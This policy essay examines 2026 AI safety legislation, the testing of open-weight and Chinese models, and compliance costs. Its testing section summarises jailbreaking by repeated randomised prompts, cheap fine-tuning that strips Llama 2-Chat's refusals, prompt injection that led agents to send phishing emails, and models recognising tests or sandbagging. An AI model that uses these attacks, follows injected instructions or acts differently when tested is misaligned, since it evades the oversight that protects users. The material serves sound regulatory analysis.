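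The government had already used much stricter methods on American companies. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off public sale. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and it waited for the government's agreement before a wider launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing without a law. In August, five Democratic senators complained about the administration's "opaque standards" for judging a model's risk (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026).

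US export controls can stop an American company from supplying foreigners, but they can't stop a company in Beijing from publishing model weights. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July without needing permission from Washington. That summer's unofficial floor therefore applied only to the companies charging higher prices.

### Three bills in Congress

In September a coalition of advocacy groups urged senators to let the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards (ARI, 2026). The three main bills before Congress differ most on who sets the standards. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

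The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the version introduced in July, would require a developer to publish its own safety framework, follow it and pay for a yearly outside audit, but it would set no binding federal safety standard. For companies in the largest class, a licensed private verifier would also assess whether safeguards are adequate, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This definition does not set a clear safety level because the bill gives no method for weighing benefits such as faster drug discovery against risks such as a small chance of an epidemic.

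These duties would apply only to a developer that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, over three years, had taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A rival that spent only $900 million on AI in that time would be exempt, even if its model were equally dangerous. The regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them, although training keeps getting cheaper. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill, and it no longer overrides stronger state laws.

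Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would create a full licensing system in which developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Private verifiers would do the checking.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a safety floor. It would require models to meet government standards and place government evaluators inside the companies. Its sponsors promise civil penalties and call it "a floor – not a ceiling", leaving states free to do more (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but Hashim and colleagues point out that most other measures would wait 18 months. China is unlikely to let American evaluators work inside Chinese companies such as Moonshot.

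| Rule | Main requirement | Who decides what is safe enough | Penalty | Does it reach a low-cost Chinese rival? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, in force | Publish and follow a plan | Developer | Up to $1 million per violation | Only above 10²⁶ operations |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish and follow a plan | Developer | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Only above 10²⁶ operations |
| EU AI Act, in force | Test models and reduce risks | Developer, subject to the Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU |
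| China's 2023 measures, in force | Pass a security assessment | Government, mainly for content | Suspension of the service | At home only |
| White House accord, voluntary | Controls, audits and board oversight | Developer | None | No |
| FRONTIER Act, bill | Publish a plan and undergo audits | Developer, checked by auditors | $1 million per violation in a June draft | Only if it spends $1 billion (July text) |
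| MONITOR Act, bill | Get approval before release | Government, using private verifiers | Blocked release | Only where officials can enforce it |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Meet federal standards | Government | Civil penalties, blocked release | Only where officials can enforce it |

The June draft's penalty comes from the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

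### Why a safety level is hard to write

Legislators have reasons besides industry lobbying to ask for plans instead of results. Bommasani and colleagues note that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation.

Suppose a law allows a model to give dangerous answers to at most 1% of harmful requests, and testers use 500 requests, so the model passes with five failures or fewer. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5% will fail this test about 4% of the time. A worse model, with a true rate of 1.5%, will pass about 24% of the time. If its developer can run the test three times and submit the best result, the worse model will pass about 56% of the time.

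A longer test with no retakes would largely solve that problem, but the result also depends on how hard the tester tries. If one attempt in 1,000 gets past a model's safeguards, a criminal who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) describes repeating harmful requests up to 10,000 times each with random changes, such as odd capital letters. This method got harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-4o to 89% of the requests. A law that sets a pass rate must therefore also specify the tester's time, skill and budget.

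Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. In 2015 regulators discovered that Volkswagen's diesel cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test. A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model wrote that it might be in a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated tester. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to this recognition, some kinds of bad behaviour became more common. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij et al., 2024) showed that a developer could also deliberately train a model to do badly on tests of dangerous knowledge while scoring normally on other tests.

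Open weights add another difficulty, because the model that passes the test may not be the one that people use. For less than $200, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) retrained Meta's Llama 2-Chat to stop refusing harmful requests, and the largest version then refused only about 1% of them. Testing the published model would not have revealed this.

Testers can allow for such tampering by doing it themselves. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it retrained the larger one to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its threshold for high risk. Developers can also limit what a model knows, in addition to training it to refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing hazardous biology from a small model's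 training text left a gap in its knowledge that survived retraining on 300 million tokens of such material. But the model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in the question.

Testing also requires enough staff. The *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) puts the annual budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, at $15 million and describes a proposal to raise it to $100 million. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a rule requiring tests before release is only as effective as CAISI's ability to keep up with every new model. It also suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent than private assessors while there are only about five frontier laboratories. Low-cost rivals would increase the number of laboratories to test.

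Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, prefers competing private verifiers because fixed rules can't keep pace with the technology (Capitol Releases). But competition could lower standards, since a developer would rather hire a lenient verifier. To prevent this, the July bill would revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approves turn out not to be safe enough.

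### What American officials found in Chinese models

In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also planted hostile instructions in the material AI agents were handling. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow the instructions, for example by sending phishing emails.

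CAISI is part of a department that promotes American industry, so its choice of tests deserves scrutiny. But the gap in compliance is too wide to be due to chance, and anyone can repeat the tests because the weights are public. The 94% figure measures how readily the model answers, not how much its answers would help a criminal. It also comes from tests of models that DeepSeek has since replaced.

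No American law treated a 94% result as a failure, so DeepSeek did not have to fix or withdraw anything, and other companies could go on selling access to its models. A draft bill of June 2026 would have given CAISI a statutory role in evaluating AI systems from the United States and its competitors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). That would produce more such reports, but they would not be binding.

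Although open-weight models are harder to control, the DeepSeek evaluation also shows that they are easier to inspect. Regulators can test a model with published weights as often as they like without telling its developer, whereas for a closed model they usually depend on the access the company gives them.

### Where a rule can reach published weights

If a Chinese developer's model fails an official test, regulators abroad have the most influence before the model is published, provided the developer wants to sell its own service in their market. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. DeepSeek's companies replied that they didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to them. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but anyone in Italy could still download the weights. Fines are even less effective, since courts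 generally won't collect another country's regulatory penalties.

Hosting companies are easier to regulate because many are American or European, with offices and bank accounts at home. A law could require them to host only models that have passed a test, to filter requests and to check who their customers are. This would affect businesses that choose open models for their price, since most would rather rent a large model than buy the machines to run it.

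However, current rules mostly do not cover hosting companies. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act apply to companies that train models, not to hosts that only run downloaded ones. In Europe, Commission guidelines generally treat a company that modifies a model as its new developer only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The $200 retraining that removed Llama's refusals would be far below that threshold.

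Cloud providers rent out machines and usually don't look at what customers run on them. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify their foreign customers and report any who train large models that could be used for cyberattacks. Such a rule could reveal a large training run, but customers who only run a model are hard to tell apart from other customers.

Governments could also forbid businesses to use untested models. Senator Josh Hawley's bill S.321 would go further and ban imports of AI technology developed in China, according to Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026). Governments can require safety tests in their own purchasing contracts without a new law. Several governments, including Australia's, banned DeepSeek's app from official devices in 2025. A contract condition also covers suppliers who build on open models, but not model users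 who never sell to the state.

Safety rules can't be enforced on private copies of a model. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, DeepSeek V4 Flash takes up about 142 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A criminal can run it on his own machine without a host, cloud account or contract.

Rules for hosts and business customers cover most of the danger that a bank's chatbot will follow a fraudster's hidden instructions, because the bank obeys the law. When the danger is an attack on outsiders, the same rules mainly inconvenience people who would never have attacked anyone, so the floor has to take effect before the developer publishes the weights.

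### The dispute over open models

Kimi K3's release turned this problem into a lobbying fight. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open models, and adds that closed developers stand to gain from the scrutiny. Days later, on 24 July, a large group of companies, including Nvidia, Meta, Google and OpenAI itself, signed Microsoft's open letter defending open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

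The letter argues that open models let startups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, and keep customers from depending on one supplier. It also argues that open models improve safety, because defenders against cyberattacks need models as strong as the attackers', outside researchers can find flaws in a model they can examine, and closed models can be stolen or fail in ways that outsiders can't see. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the signatories warn against relying on a few closed models. The letter concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace, but it opposes a ban.

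Anthropic did not sign. In a statement, Dario Amodei said the company had never asked for a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would protect AI companies from competition without stopping bad actors, who are rarely legitimate businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with less capable ones exempt.

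Both sides oppose a ban, and neither wants to restrict distillation as such. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter has a good case on software, because defenders can use the same models to repair their systems. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a vaccine takes years to develop and distribute. The letter could be right about software and Amodei about biology, which favours testing models for specific dangers over a rule about openness.

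Applying the same tests to open and closed models could still hurt open ones more, since only a closed developer can fix a failure by adding a filter on its own servers. The law firm Mishcon de Reya raised a related objection in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). It found Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible, but thought restricting access might favour large AI companies and would not stop sophisticated actors.

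Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against AI-assisted biological weapons is possible because China would suffer from them too. He also wants to keep advanced chips out of China, partly because that would make it harder to train models beyond the reach of American law. Sparse designs and distillation make chip restrictions less effective because both reduce the computing power a rival needs.

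### A case that would settle it

The European Commission is in the best position to find out whether a safety floor can be applied to foreign and open-weight models. It gained the power to fine developers only a few months ago, and that power covers foreign developers and open weights. It could choose the most capable Chinese open-weight model available in Europe and give three groups of testers the same harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, such as breaking into a practice network. One group would use the model as published. Another would first have two weeks and €10,000 to strip its safeguards. The third would have only a search engine and older open models.

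If the group with the stripped model did no better than the group without it, the model would add little danger and should pass. If the group with the model did much better, the Commission should order the developer to reduce the risk, then record what happens. The developer might ignore the order, pay a fine or change its next model. European hosts might withdraw the current model, and download counts would show how many people got it elsewhere.

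The most useful evidence would come from testing the developer's next release in the same way. If the stripped version no longer gave testers much help, the floor would have changed what a foreign developer publishes, and it can protect outsiders only at that point. If European hosts dropped the model but the next release was just as dangerous, a floor could still protect business customers, but governments would need an agreement with China or stronger defences against everyone else. If the next release was just as dangerous and hosts also kept selling the model, the floor would bind only the developers who already obey it.

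## What compliance costs and which designs keep entry open

A minimum safety standard shuts out competitors that can't afford to meet it, so the dispute over whether it entrenches large developers is partly about how much compliance costs. Published estimates run from about $34,000 a year for a reporting duty to €1.4 million for testing and documenting one very large model. A frontier developer could easily pay either sum, but the smallest developers might be unable to pay the second.

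### Published estimates

The most detailed estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models is in *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that favours binding rules. It priced the strictest version of the EU's rules then under negotiation. For each model, it assumed that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would spend at least three months on tests, an outside evaluator would test the model twice because it failed the first time, and documentation and quality management would cost €360,000. The table adds up these costs.

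| Operations used in training | Investment in the model | Compliance cost | Share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | €61 million | €0.8 million | 1.34% |
| 10²⁵ | €234 million | €1.0 million | 0.42% |
| About 2 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) | €457 million | €1.0 million | 0.22% |
| 10²⁶ | €1,993 million | €1.4 million | 0.07% |

Investment rises 33-fold from the smallest model to the largest, while the compliance cost less than doubles. The investment figures include buying the chips, so a developer that rents them would spend less on the model and a larger share of its budget on compliance. The compliance estimate leaves out sales lost to delays and refusals.

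Training budgets have grown since 2023. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) estimates that training programmes for the 2026 frontier cost hundreds of millions of dollars and reports projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model for late 2027. Compliance at The Future Society's highest figure would add about 0.5% to the cost of a $300 million model, but even the lowest figure would roughly double the cost of a small open model like Falcon.

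Some estimates look much more alarming. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) and Marino and Lane's *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) both cite earlier work that puts the cost of complying with the EU AI Act at up to 17% of what a system costs, or up to €400,000. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Germany's statistical office estimated about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year for a "high-risk" system, a category that includes software for screening job applicants. These sums could heavily burden a small software project. Applying the 17% to a $300 million model would give $51 million, far more than any itemised estimate.

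In the United States, the Commerce Department proposed in the Federal Register (2024) that companies report every quarter on training runs above 10²⁶ operations and on very large computing clusters. It estimated that this would take a total of 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US*, calculates that this is 333 hours per company. At $100.61 an hour, the rate California's analysts used for lawyers, reporting costs each company about $34,000 a year.

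Trade groups called the estimate far too low. One executive put the burden at $570,000 to $815,500 a year, at least 17 times as much, but her company handles cryptocurrency payments and doesn't train frontier models. CCIA (2024), which represents technology companies, asked for reports once or twice a year instead of quarterly. President Trump revoked the order behind the proposal in January 2025, so the estimates were never tested against actual costs. Rinehart notes that government auditors found one official paperwork estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

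None of these figures includes the cost of waiting. Suppose a startup spends $5 million a month and has $30 million in the bank. During a 90-day review before release, it would spend half its cash before the new model earned anything. A frontier developer would lose more money in total but could borrow money or sell access to its older models in the meantime.

Compliance may get cheaper as AI systems take over some of the work. The Institute for Law & AI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* expects them to run safety evaluations, compile reports and watch for incidents. Marino and Lane argue that automation would lower a barrier to entry. Automation would help small developers most with documentation, which costs them as much as it costs a large company. It would do less to reduce an outside auditor's fee or shorten a waiting period.

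### One bill, two sizes of company

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a minimum safety standard costs every developer $20 million a year, over ten times The Future Society's highest figure for one model. That would be 0.2% of revenue for a developer that takes in $10 billion and 40% for one that takes in $50 million. The small developer would have to raise its prices by 40% to cover the cost, even if it lost no customers, and would struggle to do that against models as cheap as GPT-6 Luna.

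*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) models competition between AI suppliers and finds that a fixed cost they all pay matters only if it is large enough to change which suppliers take part. Such a cost would therefore harm competition by causing companies to close or never start.

The result depends on which developers the law covers. The next table adds a third developer, which has $600 million in revenue and, unlike the other two, a model too weak to be dangerous.

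| Rule | $10 billion, dangerous model | $600 million, harmless model | $50 million, dangerous model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone must comply | 0.2% of revenue | 3.3% | 40% |
| Duty begins at $500 million in revenue | 0.2% | 3.3% | exempt |
| Duty begins at a dangerous capability | 0.2% | exempt | 40% |
| Same capability rule, shared testing bill | 0.36% | exempt | 8.3% |

The revenue threshold exempts the small developer, leaving its dangerous model unchecked, and charges the company whose model is harmless. The capability threshold covers the right models but could drive the small developer out of the market. The last row assumes that $16 million of the $20 million each company spends goes to tests that a public laboratory could run. The two covered companies split the laboratory's $32 million bill in proportion to revenue, and each still spends $4 million on its own work. The small developer's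 cost falls by $15.8 million, and the large one's rises by the same amount.

Evidence from other industries suggests that uniform rules burden small firms more than large ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The law cut technology firms' profits by 2.1%. Firms stored 26% less data, but because data is a small part of their costs, production became only 0.1% to 0.6% more expensive. The burden fell mainly on small firms, and large firms benefited as the market became more concentrated. Drug rules in the United States and Chile also hit small companies and small markets hardest.

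*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends reserving the heaviest duties for the largest companies, as India's privacy law allows. This works for privacy because a company that holds more people's data can usually do more damage. But the danger of an AI model doesn't depend on its developer's revenue, so the same approach would exempt some of the low-cost rivals that are the reason for minimum safety standards.

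### Where the duty should begin

a16z's *To help AI startups compete, use revenue-based thresholds* makes the case for revenue. Small and large companies both try to build good models, it argues, so a threshold based on training costs or computing power can't separate them, whereas revenue shows who can bear the burden. a16z is a venture capital firm that invests in startups and would gain from the exemption. It is probably right about who can pay, but that doesn't settle whose models need checking.

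New York's RAISE Act shows how the choice of threshold can change a developer's duties. An earlier version covered developers that had spent over $100 million on computing for frontier or distilled models, according to PYMNTS. The amended act uses $500 million in annual revenue instead, as National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains. Suppose a rival has spent $150 million on computing for models above 10²⁶ operations and earns $200 million a year. Under New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, it must publish basic facts about each model, such as its intended uses, and report serious incidents within 72 hours, but it doesn't have to write a safety plan or publish risk assessments.

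Bommasani and colleagues advise against using customary measures of company size, since DeepSeek showed that a small developer can build an influential and possibly risky model. Such measures can also cover a large old company that is only trying out AI. They would use training compute only as an easy first filter, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) tries to fix the compute threshold by counting all the compute a developer uses to produce the final model. A company that trained a huge model and distilled it into a small one would have to count the compute used for both. But a company that distilled a rival's model would not have to count the compute the rival used, because the principle covers only the developer's own.

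Thresholds also differ in how easy they are to apply. Bommasani and colleagues compare them by when a developer can know that it is covered and whether outsiders can check. They cite an earlier New York AI law under which companies decided for themselves whether they were covered, and few complied. The table extends their comparison to low-cost rivals.

| Duty begins at | When the developer knows | Can outsiders check? | Does it catch a cheap but dangerous model? |
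|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | End of the financial year | If the accounts are public | Not until sales grow |
| Training compute | Before training | Only with data-centre records | Often not |
| Yearly research spending | During the year | If auditors see the accounts | Only if the developer spends heavily |
| Number of users | After release | Hardly, for open weights | Only after it has spread |
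| Tested capability | After training | Yes, by repeating the tests | Yes, if the tests are good |

Only the last threshold, which is based on performance, reliably avoids the conflict between sparing small firms and covering low-cost rivals. ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) also recommends performance thresholds, because a model trained with less computing may be more dangerous than one trained with more. But under these thresholds, a developer learns that it is covered only after training, too late to follow rules about how to train. It also has to pay for testing to find out, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

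A government could pay for that first test. If a short screening cost $50,000, screening 40 models a year would cost $2 million. Only developers whose models showed dangerous abilities would face the full duty. Officials would have to choose the models themselves and check for hidden abilities.

Any sharp threshold also gives companies a reason to stay below it. In the invented example, a developer with revenue just under $500 million would owe $20 million if it grew slightly. If it kept 10 cents of each extra dollar, it would need another $200 million in sales to recover that cost.

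*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a sliding scale of controls for models that laboratories use internally, borrowed from the rules that make banks hold more capital against riskier assets. A model's score is its effective training compute multiplied by one factor for how independently it acts and another for how many systems it reaches. Higher scores bring stricter controls, and small and open-source projects avoid heavy compliance requirements. However, a rival that matched a frontier model on both factors with a fiftieth of the compute would get a fiftieth of the score. To avoid that, "effective" compute would have to include gains from better algorithms and distillation.

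### Results, procedures and who writes them

A minimum standard can require a result, such as a model that gives novices no real help with a biological weapon, or a procedure, such as an annual audit. Requiring a result lets a small developer find a cheap way to comply. It might leave hazardous biology out of its training data, as *Deep Ignorance* did, instead of employing a large team to monitor users. A required procedure costs small and large developers about the same, and a company can follow it without becoming safer.

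Some dangers don't show up in a test of the finished model. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) paper gives the examples of theft of secret algorithms and insiders sabotaging safety systems. It proposes rules for the developer as a whole, perhaps starting at a certain level of yearly spending on AI research or computing. These rules could apply only to the largest laboratories without weakening the minimum standard, because a small developer several months behind has fewer secrets to steal. Tests of released models should cover every developer whose model is capable enough to be dangerous.

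Industry bodies know the technology better than officials do, and they can revise a standard faster than a legislature can amend a law. Their largest members also have the staff to attend the meetings. New York's act requires large developers to explain how they use national and international standards and "industry consensus best practices". If five companies form the consensus, a sixth may have to copy their procedures to look responsible, even if its own method is cheaper and works as well.

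Rules drafted by government can be too vague, which favors companies with large legal departments. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Hochul objected that the original RAISE Act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Officials could set the required result and let industry bodies propose ways to meet it, provided developers may use any other method that passes the same test.

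Regulators should also publish what a standard would cost a small developer. The Commerce Department didn't do this for its reporting rule. It reasoned that no small business could afford 10²⁶ operations, so the rule couldn't significantly affect small businesses and the law required no further analysis. That was reasonable for a reporting duty in 2024, but applying the same reasoning to a minimum safety standard would leave out the cost to companies that might have entered later.

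### Sharing the cost

A public laboratory would help most with tests that each developer now has to set up for itself. California's SB 53 created a consortium to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster to support AI research and safety testing. The consortium must report on CalCompute's design and funding by 1 January 2027. National Law Review describes CalCompute as a way to give researchers and startups affordable computing, but legislative analysts warned that running it could cost the University of California a significant but unknown amount. An underfunded public laboratory could itself become a barrier to entry if small developers had to queue for tests while large ones paid private evaluators.

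New York will charge its largest developers pro rata for the office that enforces the RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that California's law has no such charge. The charge spares small developers the cost of the regulator but doesn't help with their own tests. The FDA goes slightly further, since it can waive the review fee on a small company's first drug application. For AI, fees scaled to revenue could pay for small developers' tests as well as the office. But the regulator should not depend on a few companies for its budget, so the legislature would have to fix the fees in advance.

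Developers that sell abroad may have to pay for similar tests several times. If five governments each required their own $2 million test, a developer would spend $10 million. It could save $8 million if the governments accepted one another's results. Uncertainty adds to the cost. PerceptIn, a Californian autonomous-driving startup, couldn't budget for compliance in China because it found the rules so unclear, according to Harvard Kennedy School Student Policy Review's *Why compliance costs of AI commercialization maybe holding start-ups back*.

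Mehta points to banking as a model. An international committee sets banking standards, and national supervisors apply them and recognise one another's work. New York has taken a small step in this direction by letting its regulator accept reports made under equivalent federal incident rules. Full recognition would let developers choose the most lenient tester. Governments could guard against that by withdrawing recognition from any laboratory that missed a dangerous ability planted in a test model. China's content tests would not qualify for recognition.

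An expiry date forces legislators to reconsider a rule, which should help remove one that only protects established firms. But it also makes a safety standard easy to end, since opponents need only prevent a vote. A safer design would let the threshold expire but keep the duty. California requires its Department of Technology to reassess SB 53's definitions every year, according to JD Supra's *California SB 53*. From 2028, New York's office must recommend changes in a yearly report. Neither review forces a change, so a threshold that no longer covers dangerous low-cost models could stay in place for years.

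### Signs of entrenchment

The number of companies that leave the market after a rule takes effect is not very informative by itself, because AI developers fail for many reasons and a minimum standard is meant to exclude some of these companies. Researchers should separate developers whose models failed the safety tests from those whose models passed but who left anyway or sold to a larger rival. Only the second group suggests entrenchment, and to support that conclusion it should be larger than the group that left over the same period in places without the rule.

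Companies clustering just below a threshold would be an earlier sign. If many developers stopped at 9 × 10²⁵ operations, or held their revenue at $490 million, the duty would cost them more than the growth was worth. Researchers could also compare prices for models of similar ability. If covered developers raised theirs by much more than the cost of compliance, the rule would have weakened competition. An agency that approves models should publish how long each decision took, along with the company's size and number of earlier applications, so that outsiders can see whether large firms that have applied before get quicker decisions.

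Researchers need to record prices, company sizes and training runs before New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years and lets the office decide what it must contain, so the office could ask what each company spends on compliance. Developers below $500 million don't have to file, so the state would need to survey them separately, including those that decided against training a larger model.
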